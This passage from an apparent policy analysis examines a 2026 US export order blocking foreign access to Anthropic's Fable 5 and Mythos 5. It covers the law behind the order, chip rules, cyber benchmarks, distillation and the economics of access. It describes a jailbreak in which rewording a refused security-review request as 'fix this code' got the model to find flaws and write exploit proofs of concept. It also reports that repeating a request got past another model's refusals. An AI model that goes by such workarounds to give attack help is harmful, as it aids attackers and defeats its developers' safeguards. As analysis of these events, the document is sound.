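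MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's arguments that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. A claim that an official exceeded his powers is harder to win than a claim that his decision was badly reasoned, but Legion had little choice. ECRA exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

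The court never ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that lifting the order left nothing to decide. American courts sometimes hear such cases anyway, when the dispute is likely to recur and would again end too quickly to litigate. Legion could have argued that the order lasted only 18 days and that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose it. But Legion had regained access to the model, and pursuing a test case would have been expensive.

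Lutnick withdrew the controls, but Commerce never gave up its reading of the law. His notice, quoted by Fox Business, said a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". Commerce could use the same reading in another letter.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would settle

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give Commerce much of the power Lutnick later claimed. The Remote Access Security Act adds "remote access" to the activities that ECRA covers, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. The Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk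 to national security or foreign policy.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today, and the floor debate supports them. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Democrat Gabe Amo said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves room for Commerce to argue that they cover it implicitly. Courts also tend to give limited weight to one Congress's view of what an earlier one meant. Still, Commerce wrote its letter on the assumption that there was no gap in the law, and it is awkward for the department that so many members voted to close one.

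If the bill became law, the engineer in Nairobi would lose her best argument, because Commerce would no longer have to show that anything reached her, only that she had used a controlled item in Virginia from Kenya. The same would be true of the Brazilian in Ohio, because the definition requires the user to be a foreign person away from the server but does not require crossing a border. The new power would not cover an American using Fable 5 in Paris, because he is not a foreign person, although the June letter seems to have covered him.

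Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting chips, but Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's cosponsors, included tools for offensive cyber operations among his examples. Officials saw Mythos in a similar way. Baumgartner also told the House that the bill was about users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text has no such limit, so a future Secretary could apply it to users in other countries, such as a hospital in Toronto.

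The bill would leave several of the June questions open. Commerce would still have to show that a model, or the weights and software behind it, is an item under ECRA, though this should not be difficult. The bill sets no standard of evidence for a "serious risk". It requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but it does not mention letters to individual companies.

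The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Mayer Brown described the legislation as still pending at the end of June, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December.

### Controlling the chips instead

Shipping a chip to Malaysia is plainly the export of an item. Officials can therefore control some hosted services by controlling chip exports, without deciding whether prompting a model is also an export.

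The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. For many other countries, BIS would normally approve sales up to a national cap, and for the most sensitive ones it would normally refuse. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an approved cloud company could build data centres around the world without further licences, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule would in effect have let the US government decide how much AI computing much of the world could host.

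The rule also created the first control on model weights, under entry 4E091. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) says the control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and that approval was likely only for the same 18 countries. It did not cover open-weight models.

Companies never had to follow most of this. They had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission came only on 19 November 2026, although Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025. The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It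 would have been little use to him, because it did not cover customers who only receive answers, and he would have had to revive a Biden rule that his own department had publicly abandoned.

The rule that replaced it in November is narrower. Under its new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give companies headquartered in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure for a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is

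1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and 12 million divided by 15,800 is about 760 chips, which press reports round to 750.

Indirect customers count towards the limit too, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and another 400 to a Singapore start-up that is training a model for the same company. The total is 900, so the supplier needs a licence. The data centre can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two linked sites or by withholding its customers' identities. If it refuses to give enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

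BIS has not banned these sales but will decide applications case by case. It excludes some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

The rule separately requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

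The rule took effect on 19 November. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the dates that follow from it:

- On 1 December 2026, the first monthly reports were due from exporters using the exception for American recipients.
- By 21 December, exporters must complete any shipments that were already on their way on 19 November if they want the old rules to apply.
- On 19 January 2027, the public comment period closes.
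- Data centres that were already supplying Chinese-headquartered companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027.

Companies can read this rule, check their own numbers against it and object to it, although it took effect before anyone could comment. They could do none of these things with the June letter. The rule also avoids the legal question the letter raised, which is whether remote access is already an export. If it were, officials could have regulated the rental of computing power directly. Instead, they tied the control to shipping the chips and changing their use, perhaps because they did not want to test the June theory on a whole industry.

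Because of this caution, the rule applies only where chips have left the United States. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips in Virginia, or anyone abroad who uses Fable 5 on a server there. BIS could be confident of its authority over them only if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or a court accepted Lutnick's theory.

A limit measured in hundreds of chips also doesn't restrict what users can learn from a model. It may stop a Chinese laboratory from training a large model in Johor, but a military hacker who wants a dozen answers about one software flaw needs only a few chips for a few minutes.

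## Does blocking foreign users keep the capability from adversaries?

Attackers who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could still use another American model or download a Chinese one, so the order kept a capability from them only if those models couldn't do the same work. The order also achieved little if a rival laboratory could copy the capability from a model's answers, or if Anthropic couldn't tell attackers apart from its permitted users. Researchers have tested the substitute models much more thoroughly than they have measured copying or screening.

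### What the jailbreak achieved

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, seems to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper by mid-June. Anthropic had asked her to review it. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the experiment. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and added new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's Opus to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps.

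Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use a request to fix code to look for weaknesses. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought officials were alarmed because Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which shows how to exploit a flaw and can serve as a blueprint for an attack. He told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could go on to build a complete attack by themselves. Nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and get back all the security bugs.

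The officials who spoke to Fox Business described a much bigger breach, so they may have had evidence that Moussouris never saw. If they did, they have not published it.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, and said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight models Anthropic tried on this task produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The other models might even have been easier for an attacker to use. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models Could* quotes Moussouris as saying that models without Fable 5's safeguards often answer a direct request to look for security bugs, so nobody needs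 to trick them.

Even if Fable 5 had done slightly better, a block would have achieved little. Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 would find 30 flaws in a bank's software, and Kimi K2.7 would find 28 of them. Blocking Fable 5 would keep attackers from finding only the other two.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale. It did not say how many attempts each model needed, and a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is less useful than one that succeeds every time. The models' training data may also have included the known flaws, although the planted flaws avoid that problem. However, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and neither has published a different result.

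The Commerce Department also lifted the order while Fable 5 still had the capability. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains, the new classifier only intercepts the reported type of request, and Fable 5 can still find the flaws. Opus 4.8, which answers the intercepted requests, had found them too.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. That evidence doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which the order also covered. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, so it can't cite Haiku's abilities to argue that blocking Mythos 5 is pointless.

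### How far behind the open-weight models are

An attacker blocked by every American provider would probably turn to open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, it found closed models with matching scores and counted the months between their launches.

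AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched on 16 June, four days into the Fable 5 shutdown. It matched Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks and got about as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the long attack. AISI put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

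The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the centre.)

Both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would make similar jumps. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July, did not make one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes tested it jointly and found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber ability.

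ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder reports that the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none.

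The evidence became more mixed after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own scores for the model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives results from Anthropic and the security research firm Irregular. For DeepSeek models, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* gives results from A Security, and The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives results from Vals.

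| Task | Tester | Chinese models | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws planted in web applications | A Security | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 93%, GLM-5.3 86% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 86%, the best of five | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Detect flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 84.5% | Mythos 5 83.8% | eWeek |
| Build exploits (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% | eWeek |
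| Develop working attacks on flaws | Anthropic | GLM-5.3 12% | Mythos 14% | The Straits Times |
| Attack simulated company networks | Vals | A DeepSeek model 73% | OpenAI's Daybreak 81% | The Geek |
| Complete multi-stage attacks | Irregular | GLM-5.3 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10, in a separate test | The Straits Times |

The Chinese models have roughly caught up at finding flaws, at least in these tests. A Security compared them with general commercial models rather than Mythos, and gave every model the same 100 leads, which partly indicated where to look. Most of the remaining gap is in turning flaws into attacks and in carrying out long attacks without help. Irregular's two results come from different scenarios, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

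Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern least well. They put GLM-5.3 and Mythos only two percentage points apart, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to overstate a competitor's performance. But both models failed most of the time, so the test may have been too hard to distinguish them well.

The software around a model can matter more than the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep on one kind of web flaw. The score reflects how many flaws a tool finds and how many of its warnings are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, which combines AI with other tools, scored between 53% and 61%. An attacker who builds good tools around a weaker model might therefore beat one who only types prompts into a stronger model.

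NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. If the block were perfect and covered all the leading American models, it might delay an attacker who depends on open-weight models by about half a year, which would be useful to a bank with software to repair.

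The June order could not delay adversaries that long because it covered only one company. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and AISI had named it and Mythos Preview as the spring's two big jumps in capability. GPT-5.5's safeguards presumably stopped some attacks, but Fable 5's safeguards did too.

A block would probably also matter less to the Chinese state than to an ordinary criminal. China's government may have unpublished models, which outsiders cannot measure, while a criminal gang is more likely to depend on what it can download. The Chinese security firm 360 said in June that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, had matched Mythos at finding flaws, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

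The gang may even prefer an open-weight model to a stronger hosted one. Nobody can monitor the gang's prompts or close its account, and the model's safeguards are weak. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. Open models are also cheaper. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government that pushes such users off hosted models may also lose its best chance of seeing what they are doing.

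### What a rival can copy through answers

A laboratory can distil a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, then use the grades as a reward in further training. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about laboratories that distil a competitor's model without permission.

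Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. The company said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the laboratories from network data, account records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It was highly confident in its conclusions but did not publish the underlying records.

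Anthropic did not sell Claude in China at the time, so these 16 million exchanges got past an existing block. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The pattern across accounts exposed the laboratories, because very similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same few skills. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

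Nobody has published a measurement of how much capability these exchanges transferred. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused laboratories could do with their own models. Anthropic says the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its post gives no figure.

Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits, although Moonshot claims world-class results for it on other tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because the laboratories mostly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and American safeguards would have blocked many of the answers that teach a model to attack.

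But a rival may not need those answers. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its cyber skills from more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Z.ai was not one of the three laboratories Anthropic named in February. Z.ai's account suggests that a company with a good coding model can develop much of the cyber skill itself. If so, blocking foreign users would slow such a company only a little.

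Distillation also does not give the copier the original model's weights, training code or design. The copier needs a capable model of its own to train and the chips to train it on, which is why Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation. The copier learns only from the answers to the questions it asks. Those answers may not show the stronger model's reasoning, and Moonshot made a separate effort to reconstruct Claude's.

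Moussouris wrote on 2 July that cutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had inconvenienced Chinese developers but had not slowed them. She may be right, but 18 days was too short to find out. A laboratory could spend that time training on answers it already had, or collect new ones from models still on sale.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos points to a more specific worry, that the group might distil it. Only about 200 organisations were authorised to use Mythos, so a campaign of millions of prompts should have been easier to notice than on a public service. Closing the accounts involved would have been a more direct response than blocking all foreign users.

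### Telling permitted users from forbidden ones

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, points out that sign-up forms typically do not ask for nationality. A law against money laundering requires American banks to check who their customers are, but it does not apply to AI companies. A provider that wants to check its users has to choose its own method, and each method misses different people.

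| Check | What it shows | Forbidden users it misses | Permitted users it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where the connection comes from | Foreigners living in a permitted country, and anyone whose location appears wrong | An American on a trip to a blocked country |
| Payment | The country of the card or bank account | Foreigners with a local card, and employees whose company pays | A citizen who banks abroad |
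| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Individuals, companies below the ownership limit, and those with hidden owners | American staff of a foreign-owned company |
| Identity document | Who opened the account, and usually their nationality | Anyone else who later uses the account, and citizens working for a foreign power | A permanent resident with only a foreign passport |

The right check depends on whom the government wants to exclude. Checking location is reasonable for a ban on sales to one country, and checking ownership is reasonable for a ban on that country's companies. Lutnick's order applied to foreign persons everywhere, so it required something like an identity document, the slowest and most intrusive of the four checks. Even then, the provider would know only who had opened the account. R Street also notes that the order did not stop an American from sending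 a model's answer to a foreigner.

A check can look accurate and still block mostly the wrong people. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are forbidden. Its check catches 95% of the forbidden users and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The results are:

- forbidden users stopped: 95% × 10,000 = 9,500
- forbidden users admitted: 10,000 − 9,500 = 500
- permitted users shut out: 2% × 990,000 = 19,800

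About two-thirds of the people the check blocks are permitted users, because permitted users far outnumber the rest. The ratio is much worse if the government cares only about real attackers. If there are 100 attackers among the million users, the same check stops 95 of them and blocks about 20,000 innocent people, or roughly 210 for each attacker stopped.

The 500 who get through are unlikely to be a random sample. A student who signs up from a blocked country will usually give up when the service refuses her, while an intelligence agency has the money and patience to keep trying. A check that catches 95% of all forbidden users may therefore catch a much smaller share of the adversaries among them.

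How much damage the 500 can do depends on what they want. A hacker may need only one account and a few answers, but a laboratory trying to distill the model needs a large volume of them. At the average number of exchanges per account in Anthropic's report, 500 accounts would yield about 335,000 exchanges, which is more than twice DeepSeek's total but less than 3% of MiniMax's. Screening users should therefore limit distillation more than hacking, especially if the provider also looks for patterns across accounts.

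If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the number of forbidden users who get in falls from 500 to 25, but the number of permitted users shut out almost doubles, to about 39,200. In practice, more than 25 forbidden users would get in, because the mistakes are not independent: someone who has prepared carefully for one check has probably prepared for the other.

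The alternative is to admit only organisations the provider has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This keeps out almost everyone, including most of the people who would use the model well. Unauthorised users can still get around this restriction. Those who reached Mythos Preview in April used information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The cost to defenders

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Stamos published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had 126 signatures when SC Media counted. At least 26 came from current or former heads of security, and 21 from chief executives. The signatories asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

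The signatories thought the models behind Fable 5 and Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good", and regularly used other models for the same work. They also regarded the Amazon researchers' work as ordinary defence, since any model that writes secure code must recognise insecure code. Moussouris, who signed, had helped renegotiate an international export agreement after its 2013 controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered people who report and repair flaws. She expected the June order to cause similar harm.

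Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", according to SC Media. He has a point, because if other models are nearly as good, a defender who loses Fable 5 can switch to one of them just as an attacker can. In the earlier example, the bank's security team would also lose only two of the 30 flaws by switching. Korman added that most defenders had never had Mythos anyway, because of Project Glasswing's limits. According to the letter itself, Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day, so it can't have been much use for some of their work.

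The signatories could answer that a slightly weaker tool may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to find every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. Defenders also obey the law. When Anthropic shut down both models, a hospital's security team lost them, whereas a foreign intelligence service may already have had something similar. The size of the harm is still unknown, because nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired during the 18 days. Losing Fable 5 probably did modest harm, since it had been on sale for only three days. The harm was probably greater for the few Glasswing partners that had started using Mythos 5.

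The government does not seem to have answered the letter point by point. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on 15 June, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. The closest thing to a reply is what David Sacks wrote the day before the letter, that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says the government reportedly issued the order because it reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, America's adversaries could too.

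That is probably true, but the signatories objected that adversaries would gain nothing new by doing so. Sacks assumed they would, because he thought the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities.

Politics made the disagreement harder to settle. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have worsened relations with Anthropic. Her politics don't affect whether Kimi K2.7 can find a bug, but officials might have accepted the same findings more readily from a tester they had chosen themselves than from one Anthropic had chosen.

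Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a middle position, telling CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, but only under a transparent, risk-based process with clear rules. The letter's signatories were divided over regulation, but asked that any rules be based on scientific evaluations and give developers time to fix problems.

### Findings that would change minds

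One experiment could settle much of the June dispute. CAISI could test the jailbroken Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on the same new code, with the same number of attempts, and count the flaws each model finds and the exploits it builds. If the other models did about as well as Fable 5, officials should accept that blocking Fable 5 alone protected almost nobody. If Fable 5 built full exploits that the others could not, the signatories should accept that the government had found a serious problem, even if they still disagreed with its response.

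A block on all the leading American models is a different policy, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. If the next Chinese model matches Mythos 5 at building exploits and carrying out long attacks, the block would not delay adversaries, and its supporters should drop it. Opponents should reconsider if the lag grows to a year or more, because that would give most large institutions time to make their repairs, which might justify some lost sales and some wrongly blocked users.

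People who think blocking accounts is pointless against distillation should change their minds if the accused laboratories' models fall further behind after providers have kept those laboratories out for several months. If the models keep improving at the same rate, supporters of wider bans would need a justification other than distillation.

The evidence on screening is the most limited, and providers already have some of the missing data. Anthropic could report how many of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts its location, payment and ownership checks had flagged before it noticed the pattern in their prompts. It could also report how many legitimate customers those checks had turned away over the same period.

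## Do governments or markets decide who gets access?

Blocking foreign access may do little to stop adversaries, but it determines which AI models everyone else abroad can use. Companies also turn foreign customers away or price them out without a government order. A simple model shows when a company and its home government would disagree about serving a country.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a company expects to earn revenue *R* from a country in a year and to spend *C* on serving it. Misuse there would do expected damage *D*, of which the company would pay only a share *s*. If it looks only at the money, it serves the country when

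*R* > *C* + *s* × *D*.

Its home government counts the same revenue and costs, since a profitable company pays taxes and employs people, but it also counts the damage to everyone else. It adds a strategic gain *G*, such as better-defended banks in an allied country. This gain is negative if access helps an adversary. The government favours access when

*R* + *G* > *C* + *D*.

The table gives an invented example of each outcome, in millions of dollars, for a company that would pay 10% of any damage.

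| Who favours access | Revenue | Cost | Expected damage | Strategic gain | Result for the company | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 57 | 50 |
| Neither | 100 | 40 | 700 | −50 | −10 | −690 |
| Only the company | 100 | 40 | 400 | 0 | 20 | −340 |
| Only the government | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 | −11 | 30 |

The government's result differs from the company's by *G* − (1 − *s*) × *D*. In this example, when only the company favours access, the whole difference is the $360 million of damage that others would bear. If a law made the company pay for all the damage, the company and its government would disagree only over strategic gains, and officials would need fewer orders. But no law can make a company pay more than it has. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic warns investors its liabilities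 after a catastrophe could exceed its insurance.

The model treats a government as a single decision-maker, but in the spring the White House was resisting wider access to Mythos Preview while the Treasury secretary was promising Japan access. It also assumes that both sides agree on the size of *D*, but in June officials thought the jailbreak was dangerous and Anthropic thought it was minor. They might have disagreed even if Anthropic had been liable for everything.

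### Where the cases fall

| Who favoured access | Case | What happened | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Hosted Chinese models, October 2026 | Draft export rules exempted restricted large models | Whether models on the prohibited list are exempt too |
| Both | Open models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, October 2026 | Both companies completed registration | Which models and countries they registered |
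| Both | American AI packages, November 2026 | The Commerce Department approved 33 consortia | Whether any sale depended on its help |
| Probably both | Mythos Preview for Japan's largest banks, May 2026 | The US Treasury secretary reportedly promised access | Whether the banks received it |
| Probably neither | API access from China, 2024 | OpenAI blocked it | OpenAI's reasons |
| Probably neither | Claude for Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic refused them | How much revenue it gave up |
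| Only the company | Mythos Preview for 70 more organisations, April 2026 | Officials objected, and Anthropic added about 150 in June | Whether officials had changed their minds |
| Only the company | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A binding order stopped foreign access for 18 days | How dangerous the jailbreak was |
| Only the company | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI limited the launch at officials' request | Whether officials approved each customer |
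| Only the company | Sale of Manus to Meta, 2026 | Chinese regulators cancelled it | How much they wanted a bargaining chip |
| Only the government | No confirmed case | | Whether Anthropic would have served Japan's banks so early without the request |

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is hard to classify as a government or a market decision, because the company may have acted partly in anticipation of a US order. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its listing documents that future US orders or laws could stop it from serving customers linked to China. A company that expects such an order has a reason to withdraw early and write the rules itself.

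The last row has no confirmed case, partly because governments can get what they want through loans or subsidies. If the loan or subsidy is large enough, the company wants the sale too, so the case belongs in the first group.

### What foreign customers are worth

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the company added its July to September results a week later. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $23.47 billion in the United States and $9.77 billion abroad, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Foreign customers therefore provided about 29% of revenue, down from slightly more than a third in 2025, when the American share was nearly two-thirds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays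 bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Foreigners make up a much larger share of Claude's individual users than of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) gives the company's estimate that nearly 80% of consumer use came from outside the United States. Use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States. These figures are more than a year old, and they leave out business customers, who provided about 80% of revenue according to PitchBook (2026). Still, the contrast suggests that a block on foreigners would affect most of Claude's individual users but less than a third of Anthropic's revenue.

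US government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, although Bove wrote in July that the company relied heavily on federal contracts. Officials have influence over the company because they can stop its sales to its other customers.

Zhou reports that Anthropic tells investors export restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. It also admits that its export compliance has not always worked. It has reported some of its own violations to the authorities, and outsiders have got around its controls.

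Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they show what could happen rather than what is likely. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risks over 93 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. Investors seemed fairly calm during the shutdown. Nik Martin of the German broadcaster DW wrote that traders on the prediction platform Kalshi put the chance of Anthropic announcing a listing before November at 85%, almost the same as a week earlier. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, took this to mean that the market expected the restrictions to end soon.

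Anthropic also earns revenue from customers it has identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. It estimates that they provided 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). According to Mint, they probably include AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. It is unclear how many are in countries Anthropic does not serve. If many are, the company's bans have cost it less than its written policy suggests, and stricter enforcement would cost it more.

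OpenAI's position is harder to judge. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and may go public in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Investors will have to wait for a public filing to see its foreign revenue and what the company says about export controls.

### Limits that need no order

A developer may want to serve a country but lack the computing power. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the spring, its spokesperson had denied that compute was limiting wider access to Mythos Preview. The company may have had enough for that programme, but officials' concerns about capacity now look more justified.

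When computing capacity is short, serving a retailer in Lyon means giving up the profit Anthropic could have made from one in Ohio, so the company will tend to serve whoever pays most for each hour of computing, wherever they are. It can't end the shortage quickly, because it arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, EconoTimes reports. Short-term capacity costs significantly more, and the $5 billion Anthropic spent on it in the third quarter was one of the main reasons for its operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

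Price shuts out many more people than any directive has. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, which is 2.5% of pay for an engineer who earns $800 a month and 0.2% for one who earns $10,000. Businesses that use the API pay by the token, and Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. The Business Times reports that Chinese models attract customers partly because they are cheaper.

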